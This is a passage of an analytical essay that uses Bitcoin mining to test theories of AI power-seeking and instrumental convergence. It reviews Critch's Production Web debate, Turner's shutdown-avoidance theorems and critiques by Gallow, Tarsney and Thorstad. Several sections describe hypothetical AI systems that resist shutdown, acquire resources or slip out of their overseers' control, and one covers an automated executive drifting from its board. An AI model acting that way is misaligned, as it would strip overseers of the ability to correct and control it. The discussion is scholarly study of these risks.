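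*Notes From Moloch* sorts Alexander's examples into types, including overfishing and the dollar auction. In a dollar auction, people bid for a one-dollar bill, but the runner-up also pays. Someone who has bid 90 cents and is about to lose has a reason to bid more, even past a dollar. Mining is more like a dollar auction than like overfishing, because the losers pay and their spending doesn't increase the prize. But bidders in a dollar auction can easily spend more than the prize between them, whereas free entry in mining raises expected spending only up to the reward.

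The essay is less precise than Critch's account about when people can escape. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* accepts that many of the world's problems come from how people respond to incentives, but argues that people can make progress if they try hard enough. The fishing and mining cases suggest that whether they succeed depends partly on who can join the competition. A fishing village can agree on quotas if it can keep other boats out. If Bitcoin miners agreed to run fewer machines, mining would become more profitable for anyone outside the agreement, and Bitcoin's rules let anyone mine.

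### The claim that whole systems seek resources

*Convergence Before Autonomy* (Flyxion, 2026), a self-published monograph, goes further than Critch or Alexander. Its central claim is that markets, bureaucracies and institutions that use AI already show instrumental convergence as whole systems, acquiring resources and resisting interference even if nobody inside them intends it.

Flyxion starts by defining an optimizer broadly, as a system with a set of possible states, a score L that is lower for better states, and some way of adjusting its behaviour that tends to reduce L with limited resources. No part of the system needs to know what L is. A network of agents is a "distributed optimizer" if the agents' combined behaviour reduces the expected value of L over some period and each agent responds to signals related to L. Flyxion then states a lemma and a theorem. According to the lemma,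 if the agents influence one another strongly enough, the network behaves like a single optimizer with the same score. According to the theorem, any optimizer that is short of resources and can affect its own supply will tend to acquire more, resist interference, protect its score from being changed and gather useful information.

Flyxion describes the lemma as an instance of established results about consensus in networks, but does not prove it. The standard consensus results show that agents who repeatedly average their values with their neighbours' end up with the same value. The argument needs agents to work towards a shared goal, which is different from reaching agreement.

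The definition already assumes much of it. Flyxion's example of a shared score in a market is aggregate profit, with price signals carrying the information to individual firms. Miners are a good test of this, because every machine one miner adds reduces what all the others earn. The lemma measures mutual influence by a number called λ₂. In a network where all n members affect one another equally, λ₂ = n/(n − 1), the highest possible value. But free entry drives the miners' combined profit to zero, whereas a single optimizer maximizing that profit would act like the monopolist described earlier, who could mine on a laptop. So the network does not qualify as a distributed optimizer of aggregate profit, however strongly its members affect one another.

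The theorem becomes uninformative if we choose the score afterwards to be something miners do improve, such as the hash rate. Anything that grows improves a score that measures its own size. The hash rate also falls when the reward falls far enough.

Flyxion only sketches the theorem's proof, and the sketch has another gap. Flyxion argues that more resources make more improvements possible, so the adjustments that reduce L will also favour acquiring resources. But a system that always takes the step that reduces L now will not necessarily make an investment that reduces L only later. That requires something in the system to plan ahead, or selection to have favoured systems that behave as though they plan ahead. A mining company, for example, buys machines because its managers expect to earn money from them later.

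The monograph's historical examples do not depend on the theorem and are more convincing. Faster cars shortened journeys at first, but people then moved further out and shops and offices spread, until travelling took about as much time as before. For a similar reason, more efficient mining chips have not reduced the mining network's power bill. In both cases people responded to the improvement by travelling or mining more, and this explanation does not require treating the road network or the mining network as an optimizer.

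### Would aligned firms still run out of control?

In the comments on Critch's post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked what goes wrong in the Production Web. A firm whose AI systems did what its shareholders wanted would also automate, trade with other automated firms and produce as efficiently as it could. Christiano asked at what point such a firm would use its resources against its shareholders' interests. He argued that competition explains why firms produce and reinvest, but not what people do with the proceeds. If food and oxygen were running out, aligned systems would put as much effort into securing them as into building factories. Christiano concluded that the systems in the story must be misaligned in the ordinary sense, and that fixing this would prevent the disaster. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, had raised the same objection.

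Critch replied that alignment comes in degrees, and that treating "almost aligned" as "aligned" is dangerous. He pointed out that 1 raised to the millionth power is still 1, but 0.9999 raised to the millionth power is not (it is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴). The comparison is only suggestive, because it depends on small errors multiplying and nobody correcting them.

Critch also described how a board might lose control of an automated chief executive. At first, the system regularly checks its decisions with the board. This slows the company down, so the board tells it to make more decisions alone. The system may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less well, but the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but none can arrange an agreement. Critch sees this as a failure of bargaining between companies whose systems mostly follow instructions.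 Christiano thought it was a textbook case of misalignment, because alignment research is supposed to prevent systems from keeping their owners happy from day to day while drifting away from what the owners want.

This is partly a disagreement about words, but they also disagreed about how much a company gains by neglecting human interests. Christiano thought the gain was small. He estimated that if everyone else saves 99% of their income and you save 95%, your share of the world's wealth will have fallen by about half by the time the economy is 10,000 times larger. A simple model gives an even smaller loss. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the share of income saved, yours will have grown by a factor of 10,000^(0.95/0.99), or about 6,900, so your share will have fallen by less than a third.

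Critch agreed that looking after humans would take few resources in the long run, but he worried about the early years. In his example, two societies both want to preserve human values, but a group in one of them starts to care only about efficiency and power. Its society pulls ahead, and the other copies the group's methods to keep up. Christiano asked why that group would pull ahead of people who care about human welfare but also invest for the future. Critch answered that groups with simple, shared values find it easier to coordinate. Christiano objected that the firms in the story compete with one another. He argued that an American manufacturer would lose money if it gave its best techniques to Chinese rivals, so competition would not favour such cooperation. Critch suggested that firms with better bargaining tools could still find deals that benefited both sides, but he did not give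 the concrete mechanism Christiano wanted.

Carl Shulman, another commenter, doubted that governments would let the process run to the end. He pointed out that the United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China together had about two-fifths of the world economy and an even larger share of the AI and computing industries. He argued that aligned AI advisers would warn these countries' leaders that they were about to die. Critch was less confident that governments would step in. He estimated at least a 10% chance this century that rival societies would gradually give up control of their technology until humanity died out, compared with about 3% for a takeover by a single power.

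Rohin Shah, who writes a newsletter about alignment research, suggested that the Production Web story needs both poor coordination and poorly aligned AI, and would no longer be very plausible if people largely fixed either one. Critch agreed. His agreement is hard to reconcile with the view that competition under a reward is enough, at least for this kind of catastrophe.

Mining gives each side some support. A mining company can follow its owners' wishes perfectly and still take part in a contest that uses up nearly the whole reward. For these companies, the answer to Christiano's question is that the resources go to power suppliers and chip makers, because the owners are competing for a prize that their spending cannot enlarge. But the owners are still in control. They can switch off the machines when mining stops paying, and over time their combined spending does not exceed what they expect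 to win. Christiano thought competition could do serious harm through war or a race to claim resources in space, which are also contests over things the competitors do not create. How far his objection succeeds therefore depends on how much of an automated economy would consist of such contests rather than making things people want.

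## The view that resource acquisition comes from agents with goals

Christiano traced the disaster in the Production Web to what its AI systems were trying to do. Many AI safety researchers explain resource acquisition in general the same way. On this view, resources accumulate because agents have goals, and more resources make almost any goal easier to achieve. Bitcoin's electricity use is then the sum of many purchases that buyers each made for a reason.

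### From harmless goals to gathering resources

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that an AI system with a harmless goal can still be harmful. He described several "drives", or tendencies that a sufficiently advanced system will have unless its designers counteract them. Even without greed or a survival instinct, a system with a goal has reason to understand and improve its own workings, to protect itself, and to acquire resources and use them efficiently. In an example from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, a machine that has to prove a mathematical conjecture might turn the whole planet into computers. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, points out that the machine could do this without ill will, because it searches for the plan most likely to produce a proof, and any resources it leaves to people lower its chances.

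In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) turned the idea into two general theses. According to the orthogonality thesis, more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so we cannot infer a system's goals from its intelligence. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, certain things, including survival, resources and better technology, would raise the chance of success for a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Most of the later dispute is about whether that conclusion follows.

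In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom applied the argument to a system that wants only to calculate the digits of π. He argued that in many situations it would have reason to acquire unlimited resources and remove threats, and that humans might be both a resource and a threat. Gallow quotes Bostrom's conclusion that existential catastrophe is the "default outcome" of creating machine superintelligence.

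In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Carlsmith limited the argument to systems that have advanced capability, plan their actions and understand power. According to the summary in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), advanced capability means outperforming the best humans at tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research, business strategy, engineering or persuasion. Planning means making and carrying out plans using a model of the world. Carlsmith calls the third condition "strategic awareness". The system must plan with a model good enough to answer questions like "what would happen if I had access to more computing power" about as well as a human could.

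By these conditions, a Bitcoin mining company plans, since its managers can estimate what another thousand machines would earn, but the machines themselves only compute hashes and have no model of anything.

Carlsmith's own argument, like the case of Bitcoin, concerns a combined effect. Its premises are that by 2070 it will be possible to build such systems and there will be strong incentives to do so, and that misaligned ones will be much easier to build than aligned ones while still looking attractive to use. Some of these would seek power over people, and in aggregate this would disempower humanity. The argument doesn't require any single system to aim at that outcome, but it does require some systems to seek power. Carlsmith treats the premises as uncertain, and he put the overall chance of such a catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, later raising it to more than 10%.

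### A mathematical definition of power

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) set out to prove a version of the convergence claim in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They describe an environment as a set of states that an agent can move between. A reward function R represents one possible goal by giving each state a number. A discount rate γ between 0 and 1 sets how much the agent values later rewards relative to earlier ones. The optimal value V*(s, γ) is the most reward an agent with goal R can collect starting from state s.

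Someone who doesn't know the agent's goal can average this value over many possible goals. With two adjustments, that average is the paper's definition of power:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the starting state, which the agent cannot influence. The factor (1 − γ)/γ keeps POWER from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. An action counts as power-seeking, compared with another action, if it leads to states with higher POWER.

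Suppose a robot stands at a fork. The left path leads to shutdown, where it stays forever. The right path leads to a hub with three rooms, and the robot can enter any one of them and stay there. Each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Shutdown has only one possible future, so its POWER is the average of a single draw, 1/2. From the hub, the robot can pick the best of three rooms. The best of n draws averages n/(n + 1), so the hub's POWER is 3/4.

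If the robot is so patient that only its final state matters, it will head for whichever of the four end states has the highest reward. Each is equally likely to be the highest, and three of them lie beyond the hub, so the robot goes to the hub in three-quarters of draws. This fraction is the same for any continuous reward distribution, provided all four rewards come from it, whereas the POWER figures depend on the distribution. With 99 rooms instead of three, the robot would go to the hub in 99% of draws. A robot that cared only about its next step would instead compare the hub's own reward with the reward of shutdown, and would choose each in half of draws.

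The theorem holds without a random draw. With any four different rewards, say 10, 7, 4 and 1, there are 24 ways to assign them to the four end states, and only six of these put the 10 on shutdown. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that if one set of final options contains a relabelled copy of another, at least as many rearrangements of any reward function favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. A system that shuts down can reach nothing else, so avoiding shutdown is optimal under most rearrangements. In Pac-Man, for instance, most reward functions favour staying away from the ghosts, even if they are nothing like the game's real score.

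The proofs cover environments with a finite number of states and agents that see everything and choose perfectly. They apply more directly to avoiding shutdown and keeping options open than to acquiring energy or money. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that patient optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, and they say they do not yet formally understand when seeking POWER takes it from anyone else. The conjecture is plausible, since a robot with a full battery can usually reach more places than one with an empty one. But a robot has to give something up to buy a battery, and the fork example doesn't include that tradeoff.

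### Agents that do not choose perfectly

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption of perfect choice. It covers any decision procedure with an adjustable setting, such as a reward function. The procedure is retargetable from a set of outcomes A to another set B if some fixed rearrangement turns every setting that makes it favour A into one that makes it favour B. If n different rearrangements do this and never produce the same new setting twice, at least n times as many settings make the procedure favour B as make it favour A. In the robot example, A is shutdown, B is the three rooms and n is 3.

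The paper's simplest example is a Pac-Man who can end the game by meeting a ghost, eating a cherry or eating an apple. A player who maximizes utility is retargetable from death to fruit. If death has utility 10, the cherry 5 and the apple 0, swapping the values of death and the cherry sends him to the cherry, and another swap sends him to the apple. A procedure that reads a number from 1 to 6 and meets the ghost only on a 1 is also retargetable, as is one that picks an ending at random. A procedure that goes to the ghost whatever the setting is not retargetable.

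The random procedure, which seems to show that a system without preferences can seek power, picks an ending at random and then chooses the moves that reach it. Suppose a player has five possible first moves and four of them are fatal. Someone who picks a move at random dies 80% of the time, whereas someone who picks a random ending and steers towards it will usually survive if most endings follow the safe move. The result therefore does not depend on perfect choice, but it still assumes a player that can select actions for where they lead, which is most of what makes something a goal-directed agent.

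Turner and Tadepalli also argue that better training methods make systems more retargetable. They use the example of *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which players collect treasure in a temple full of traps. An older learning algorithm called DQN never learned to leave the first room, so changing the rewards for items could not have made it leave. Suppose another algorithm could also explore the next three rooms, where there is a sword. If a key in the first room were worth more than the sword, the trained player would stay, but if the two values were swapped, it would leave to get the sword. Developers want algorithms they can direct to many different tasks, so Turner and Tadepalli expect useful AI to become more retargetable over time.

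They say the results are no cause for concern if the system shares human interests, if it is not retargetable, or if it is retargetable only over individual actions and not over final outcomes, as with the player who picks moves at random.

### Is the mining network retargetable?

Turner and Tadepalli do not discuss markets or mining networks, and their proofs do not cover them. But a mining network is highly retargetable if one treats its payment rule as the adjustable setting and whatever people accumulate under it as the outcome. Bitcoin pays for hashes, so people have accumulated machines that compute them. If the rule paid for disk space, they would accumulate disks. If it paid them in proportion to the coins they locked up as a deposit, as proof-of-stake networks do, they would accumulate coins.

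Switching from one resource to another does not show a tendency to acquire more, however, because that would require most settings to lead to acquisition. Suppose the rule can divide the reward by hashes, by disk space, by deposited coins or equally among people who have proved their identity. The first three lead people to compete to buy more of whatever counts. Equal shares do not, if nobody can buy a second identity. So three of the four rules lead to acquisition, the same proportion as in the robot example. But the proportion depends entirely on which rules are on the list. If the list also included three rules based on things money can't buy, only three of the seven would lead to acquisition.

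The acquisition also happens for a different reason in each case. The robot goes to the hub to reach the rooms beyond it, so the hub is a means to something else. Bitcoin's rule pays miners directly for hashes, so they produce hashes. The hashes protect the ledger, but the rule does not pay more when the ledger needs more protection. The network can therefore be retargetable without seeking power in Turner and Tadepalli's sense.

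The mining network's flexibility comes mainly from the machines' owners. A machine built to compute SHA-256 hashes cannot store files. If the network began rewarding disk space instead of hashes, an owner who wanted to keep earning would replace the machines with disks, while an owner who mined purely out of habit would carry on as before. If every owner mined out of habit, the network would not adapt to the new rule, at least until competition replaced them.

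### How much does convergence predict?

Gallow questions whether agents will pursue whatever would be useful to them. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his aims, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Similarly, an AI system that wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to hoard resources first, because that would delay the milk. Calling such drawbacks trivial for a superintelligence, as people sometimes do, assumes something about its desires, because a drawback is something an agent wants to avoid. The orthogonality thesis gives reason to avoid such assumptions.

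To see what follows from rationality alone, Gallow imagines a superintelligence, Sia, whose desires are selected at random. In a one-off choice between two actions, she is equally likely to prefer either. With three or more options, she is more likely to choose those that leave less to chance. If an action is sure to lead to one result, its value to Sia depends on how much she happens to like that result. If an action could lead to any of four results with equal probability, her likes and dislikes partly cancel out. If her desires for different results are independent and normally distributed, as Gallow assumes, the expected value of the second action varies only half as widely as that of the first. It is less often extreme, so the action is less often the best of several.

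A one-off choice is a poor test of whether an agent will seek resources, because resources are useful for what the agent does afterwards. Gallow also studies sequences of choices, and finds that Sia tends to preserve her present desires and to favour actions that allow more choices later. For example, if she is offered a different one of five prizes each day, and the game ends when she takes one, she is likely to pass on the first, since it has only a one in five chance of being her favourite. This example has the same structure as the fork with the hub, so here Gallow and Turner and colleagues largely agree about the mathematics.

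They disagree about how it relates to resources or survival. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which gives her the same choice again if she survives. Roulette allows more choices later, so if her desires are random, she is more likely to play, even though it may kill her. Gallow finds no general bias towards acquiring resources, improving oneself or staying alive. But his models do not include a resource that would improve her chances whatever she did next.

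Tarsney describes a situation by the set of lotteries it makes available, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. In his simplest sense, an agent gains power if it can still bring about every lottery it could before and some new ones. An agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose the more powerful position. If the range of lotteries expands in every direction, almost every agent that maximizes expected utility will choose the more powerful position, and will even accept some small risk to get it. Money, energy and computing power come close to this stronger kind of power because they help with nearly any project. Tarsney admits that this is an idealization, since most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others.

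Those trade-offs limit what the thesis can predict. Suppose, based on an example in Tarsney's proof, that there are four possible outcomes and an agent has two options. The first option lets the agent rule out one outcome and get one of the other three at random. The second lets it choose one outcome and get that with probability 1/2, or any of the others with probability 1/6 each. An agent that is content with anything except one terrible outcome is certain to avoid it under the first option, but avoids it with probability 5/6 under the second. An agent that wants one outcome and doesn't care about the rest gets it with probability 1/3 under the first option and 1/2 under the second. Because these agents would choose differently, no ranking of the options by power can predict both choices without some information about the agents' goals.

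Tarsney proves that no definition of power can rank every pair of options and still predict what agents with unknown goals will tend to choose. His results are most informative about an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which would be useful for almost any goal. They are much less informative about settings like mining, where many agents check one another and pursuing power is risky.

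Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates two claims within Bostrom's thesis and adds a third, much stronger one:

- **Goal realization:** some things would help with a wide range of goals.
- **Goal pursuit:** a wide range of agents are likely to pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic goal pursuit:** they are likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity.

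Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, and he hopes for his salary every month, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people. An argument for catastrophe has to show that an agent would use such harmful means to get resources, and Thorstad thinks neither the informal arguments nor the theorems show this.

Thorstad tests the theorems by replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large set of connected states that an agent can never leave and where it only does harmless things, such as counting sheep. If the left path in the robot example led to five such states instead of one, five-eighths of draws would favour it over the three rooms. If that were realistic, designers could easily get AI systems to settle into harmless states. It seems more likely that any sensible system would treat all the sheep-counting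 states as much the same, and that counting states is therefore not a reliable guide to behaviour. This weakens the argument about shutdown too. The number of states depends partly on how finely somebody chooses to describe the world.

He also doubts that we can learn much about a real agent by rearranging its goals. If he met an old woman at a crossing, he could help her, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. Most rearrangements of his values would favour a crime, but it doesn't follow that he was nearly a criminal. Neither upbringing nor training assigns values to outcomes at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify good rewards, but they think it may be hard to find ones that do not encourage harmful power-seeking. The risk therefore depends on how accurately training transmits the goals that designers intend, which cannot be determined from a theorem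 about rearrangements.

Thorstad is fairly optimistic on this point. He used a scenario from the computer scientist Stuart Russell to ask the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer sooner. It refused, citing moral reasons. Turner replies to this kind of argument that a system may know what people want and still not do it. An answer to a hypothetical question is also weak evidence, and experiments in which AI agents control resources are a better test.

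### Miners as ordinary profit-seekers

The dispute about random goals matters less for Bitcoin, because miners are known to want coins worth more than the cost of mining them. The convergence thesis still explains why it makes so little difference who the miners are. People saving for retirement, companies with shareholders and governments short of foreign currency all have a use for money. Proponents of this view can reply to Critch that mining continues whichever agents take part because nearly every agent wants the money it pays.

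Bitcoin's first eighteen months support that reply. The software already issued new coins and adjusted the difficulty, but the coins had no market price. Over that whole period, the network used less electricity than it would use in two seconds at the rate Cambridge estimated for June 2024. The main difference by 2024 was that coins could buy things. In the formula cH = R, R has a value in dollars only because people want the coins, although the formula makes that value look like a property of the rule.

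Since then, miners have bought nearly all their electricity because they expected a profit. The early enthusiasts did not expect one, but they had other aims, such as trying out a new kind of money. When power became too expensive, firms switched machines off, as an agent with a goal would. Claim (a), that a total can grow though no participant aims at it, is therefore true of Bitcoin. Bitcoin does not support claim (b), that a total can grow though no participant has goals. Claim (c) is true of the firms, because they use the machines to get coins and the coins to get other things.

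On this view, an ordinary mining company counts as power-seeking because it gathers resources that help with further goals. That makes Bitcoin an awkward example of resource acquisition without power-seeking, since the network contains many power-seeking agents, although none of them seeks the total resources the network acquires. Thorstad's distinction keeps this from sounding alarming. A company that signs a new electricity contract is pursuing money, but it pays for the electricity and stops when the price is too high. Because "power-seeking" covers both this company and Minsky's planet-eating machine, we learn little about how dangerous an agent is from finding that it seeks power in this broad sense.

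If the miners' goals really drive the total, changing those goals should change it. An extension of the earlier contest formula shows by how much. Suppose that each of n equal miners counts a dollar of any other miner's profit as worth w dollars of her own. With w = 0 she is selfish, and with w = 1 she cares about everyone's profit equally. She now has to weigh what her extra machines cost the others, and total spending becomes

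cH = (1 − w) × R(n − 1)/n

Ten selfish miners together spend 90% of the reward competing for it. If each gives the others' profits half the weight she gives her own, they spend 45%, and as that weight approaches one, their spending falls towards zero. The rule and the reward are the same throughout. Tarsney observes that one agent's power need not come at another's expense. If each friend in a group would accept any pizza toppings another suggested, each has complete control over the order. Miners compete for a fixed prize, so their interests conflict more than the friends' do, but in a closed group a change of goals would remove their reason to outspend each other.

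Anyone can start mining Bitcoin, so if the ten considerate miners cut their spending to 45% of the reward, selfish newcomers replace the missing machines, just as they did when one owner quit over the climate. Once total spending is back at the full reward, mining is no longer worthwhile for anyone who takes the harm to others into account, so the considerate miners quit. Goals do determine total spending, but they include the goals of everyone who could start mining, and a remedy that works by changing individual agents has to reach all of them.

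Turner's theorems are the most formal support for the agent-centred view, but he also allows that people could lose control without any agent that wants power. His dissertation opens with two imagined futures. In one, highly intelligent agents collude and take resources from people because their goals require it. In the other, even small firms can afford AI systems that compete for people's attention and money as intensely as Facebook does. Thousands of these narrow systems are in use worldwide, and people can no longer get rid of them. Each firm in that future still has an aim, as each miner does, and if one firm made its system less aggressive, the others would get its customers' attention.

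## The view that the network itself behaves as an agent

Both views so far treat the Bitcoin network as a result of what miners do. On a third view, the network is itself an agent whose goal is to keep running, and it obtains electricity because that helps it do so. If this is right, claim (c) is true of the network as well as of the mining firms, and an observer who saw a strategy behind the network's size would be correct.

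### Bitcoin as a form of life

In *DAOs, Democracy and Governance* (2016), Ralph Merkle, one of the inventors of public-key cryptography, called Bitcoin the first example of a new form of life. He argues that Bitcoin lives because it provides a service that people want and "can pay people to keep it alive". It pays them in new coins and fees, which have value as long as other people want coins.

Computers in many countries run copies of the software and constantly exchange messages. If someone corrupts one copy, the others ignore it. Merkle expects that the network would survive a nuclear war that destroyed half the planet. To shut it down by force, someone would have to find every computer that runs it. He thinks the only realistic way to kill it is to make its service so obsolete that nobody wants it. It would then "starve to death" because it would have nothing to pay people with.

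The network can do all this without thinking, just as a bacterium takes in nutrients and repairs itself without any idea of the future. Merkle also expects selection among such systems, because anyone can write a new one and only those that people find useful will earn enough to continue. After many rounds, the survivors would be good at getting people to maintain them, even if nobody had designed them for that.

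He exaggerates when he writes that nobody can change or corrupt Bitcoin. Its users can change the rules if enough of them install new software, and anyone with most of the network's computing power can rewrite recent payments. The second weakness provides the best argument for the third view, because the electricity that miners use protects the network against it.

### Electricity as the price of survival

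The computers on the network accept whichever valid chain of blocks took the most work to produce. Suppose an attacker with more than half of the computing power sends coins to an exchange and withdraws dollars for them. Meanwhile she secretly mines another version of the ledger, in which she sent the same coins to herself. Once she has the dollars, she publishes her version. If it contains more work, the other computers switch to it, and she has both the dollars and the coins.

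The economist Eric Budish (2024), in *Trust at Scale*, calculates how much mining it takes to make such an attack unprofitable. He starts from the free-entry result, cH = R, which sets the miners' spending per block equal to the block reward. The attacker needs A times as much capacity as the honest miners, where A is greater than 1. If the attack lasts for the time in which honest miners would find t blocks, it costs A × t × cH. To deter her, this has to be more than V, the amount she could gain:

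A × t × cH > V

Since cH = R, the reward has to satisfy

R > V/(A × t)

The cheapest attack uses more than a bare majority of the mining capacity. In Budish's main case, the attacker spreads her payments over six blocks and the exchange waits for another six before releasing the money. With 5% more capacity than the honest miners, she gains on them so slowly that the attack takes about 57 blocks and costs 59 times what they spend per block. With 43% more, she needs only about 14 blocks, and the attack costs 20 times what they spend per block (1.43 × 14). To deter the attack, the reward for each block therefore has to be at least 5% of what an attacker could gain.

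In the earlier example, a reward of $200,000 per block and a cost of $10 per unit gave a network of 20,000 units. The attacker would need 28,600 units for 14 blocks, at a cost of about $4 million. She would lose money if she could steal only $1 million. But if she could steal $40 million, the network would have to be ten times as large to deter her, with 200,000 units and a reward of $2 million per block. At the same costs per unit, it would use ten times as much electricity.

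Budish compares this to a bank that relies entirely on guards at the door. An ordinary bank can also call the police, who protect many banks at once, and fear of prison deters most would-be robbers. Bitcoin in its pure form has only the guards, so the cost of protection rises in proportion to what there is to steal. He calculates that deterring a billion-dollar attack would cost $2.6 trillion a year.

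On this reading, the network has to consume electricity to survive, and needs more of it as people entrust more wealth to the ledger. Alsindi's *The Indifference Engine*, a proposal for a book critical of Bitcoin, says that the network wants security through time, that proof of work reduces this to energy, and that no amount of energy will ever be enough. The last claim is wrong. Miners stop adding machines when H reaches R/c, so the size of the reward limits how much energy the network uses.

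### Subgoals that nobody wrote into the protocol

An agent that wanted to survive would probably also pursue subgoals that help it survive. The mining industry has developed several features that could be taken for such subgoals, although none of them are in Bitcoin's rules.

Custom chips are the best example. Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's pseudonymous designer, expected miners to use ordinary computers, but since 2013 most mining has been done by chips that can do little except compute SHA-256 hashes. Budish estimates that all of Amazon's cloud computers would supply only about 0.05% of the network's hash rate. An attacker would therefore need specialised machines, which would become worthless if the attack destroyed confidence in the coin.

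This makes an attack far more expensive. Budish assumes a reward of $250,000 per block, roughly what miners were earning when he wrote. In the calculation above, that would deter attacks worth up to $5 million. But if the attacker also stands to lose her machines, she risks about $12.5 billion, or 2,500 times as much. Budish thinks this may explain why nobody has yet attacked Bitcoin successfully. However, the protection works only if an attack makes the price collapse, and someone who had bet on a collapse would welcome one. In April 2024, traders on the major cryptocurrency exchanges held about $24 billion of Bitcoin futures, contracts that allow such bets.

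Miners have also found new sources of energy. Some put generators beside remote oil wells to burn gas that producers would otherwise flare because no pipeline could take it to customers. No rule in the protocol requires anyone to look for stranded gas, but a network that needed cheap energy to survive would benefit if people did.

Lobbying is the most striking case because it looks like self-defence. In March 2022, the European Parliament's economic affairs committee considered a clause in the Markets in Crypto-Assets regulation (MiCA) that would have set environmental standards for cryptocurrencies sold in the European Union. Opponents saw it as a ban on proof of work. Cryptocurrency companies campaigned against it, and the committee voted it down. A ban could have cut demand for coins, which would have lowered the value of the block reward and left the network, Merkle's organism, with less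 money for mining.

### Three tests of agency

Critch declined to call such processes agents. He offered an informal test for agency, but more definite tests exist, and they give different results for the Bitcoin network.

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an **optimizing system** as one that tends to move towards a small set of target states from any starting point in a larger set, called the basin of attraction, even if something disturbs it along the way. A ball in a valley is an optimizing system because it rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes, and does so again after a push. Rolling billiard balls are not, because moving one of them changes the arrangement in which they come to rest. A bottle cap is not an optimizing system either, because it keeps water in the bottle but does not return water that has spilled.

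Bitcoin's difficulty adjustment brings the time between blocks back towards ten minutes from a wide range of starting points, so the network passes the test for that target. It also passes for electricity use if the reward (R) and the cost per machine (c) stay the same, because miners join or leave in a way that brings the number of machines back towards R/c. This doesn't show how well the network has recovered from real disturbances.

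Something can pass this test without being an agent. Flint's example is a tree, which keeps growing towards its full size after someone cuts off a branch. He counts the tree as an optimizing system but not as a goal-directed agent. The Bitcoin network resembles a tree in two other ways. Neither has a separate part that optimizes the rest, and both are hard to redirect because the change has to be made in many places. Giving a tree differently shaped leaves would mean changing the DNA in all its cells, and getting Bitcoin blocks every five minutes would mean persuading people all over the network to change their software. In a robot, by contrast, changing a few memory cells can be enough to give it a different destination.

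Kenton and colleagues summarise the philosopher Daniel Dennett's **intentional stance** as the view that an agent is something whose behaviour we can usefully understand as an attempt to achieve an objective. The system can be made of anything, but describing it as an agent has to be useful. Merkle's description predicts that the network will survive if the police close one data centre, but so does the simpler idea that other miners will take over the lost revenue.

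The two descriptions lead to different predictions about what happens when the reward falls. We would expect a network that wanted to survive to keep up its defences as long as the ledger still held a lot of wealth, but we would expect miners who want profits to switch machines off. Some machines did stop when the coin price dropped in early December 2026, as the expected difficulty cut shows. Explaining the network's behaviour by miners' profits therefore predicts more than explaining it by the network's will to live.

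A system passes Kenton and colleagues' causal test if it would adopt a different policy if its actions affected the world differently. The mouse passed because it started going left when the cheese moved. Their paper also has a test for whether an agent values something for its own sake or only as a means. An experimenter breaks the link between that thing and whatever it leads to, and checks whether the agent still responds to changes in how it can get the thing.

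Suppose the mouse is equally likely to get cheese wherever it ends up. It then stops adapting to how icy the floor is, because its position was only a means of getting cheese. If it kept adapting, that would be evidence that it cared about the position itself. The same procedure can test whether electricity in mining is a means to the network's survival or simply what the rule pays for.

### Would the network stop buying electricity it did not need?

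Suppose everyone came to trust a notary who signed each valid block, and the software accepted only signed blocks but still paid the same block reward for hashing. Hashing would no longer protect the ledger. If the network bought electricity in order to survive, it would now stop buying it. But if the price of a coin stayed the same, miners would buy as much electricity as before, because each hash would still earn the same amount.

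In the reverse case, with no notary, hashing would still protect the ledger, but the software would pay nothing for it. The network would need as much electricity as before, but most miners would switch off their machines. Some people with large holdings of coins might mine at a loss to protect their savings, but everyone else would have an incentive to leave the expense to them.

These are thought experiments, but the protocol's code supports the same conclusion. Nothing in it measures how much an attacker could steal, and the scheduled halvings of the reward go ahead whether or not the ledger is in danger. Budish's inequality gives the reward the network would need to be safe, but his model takes the reward as given and does not describe a process that raises it to that level.

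If anything, fear of an attack would weaken the network's defences, when an agent protecting itself would be expected to strengthen them. People who expected an attack would sell their coins, which would lower the price and make the reward worth less. Miners would then switch off machines, making an attack cheaper. In the example with 20,000 units, halving the price would eventually shrink the network to 10,000 units and reduce the cost of an attack from $4 million to $2 million.

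Defenders of the third view could reply that the reward does follow the need for security, though indirectly. As more people use Bitcoin, there is more to steal, but the price of a coin usually rises too, which pays for more mining. This may have kept the network safer than a fixed dollar reward would have. But the price depends on how much people want coins, and they may want them for reasons that have little to do with what an attacker could gain.

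Published estimates also give little sign that Bitcoin's spending on security matches its need. Alsindi cites an estimate by Tsabary and colleagues that Bitcoin pays at least twice as much for security as it has to. Under Budish's model, it may spend too little if the value of the mining machines is left out. At the early December 2026 price of about $41,400 per bitcoin, the new coins in a block were worth about $129,000, enough to deter attacks worth only about $2.6 million. Including the machines raises that figure to billions of dollars. These estimates rest on different assumptions about attackers, and a system that bought security as a means to an end would need some way to choose between them.

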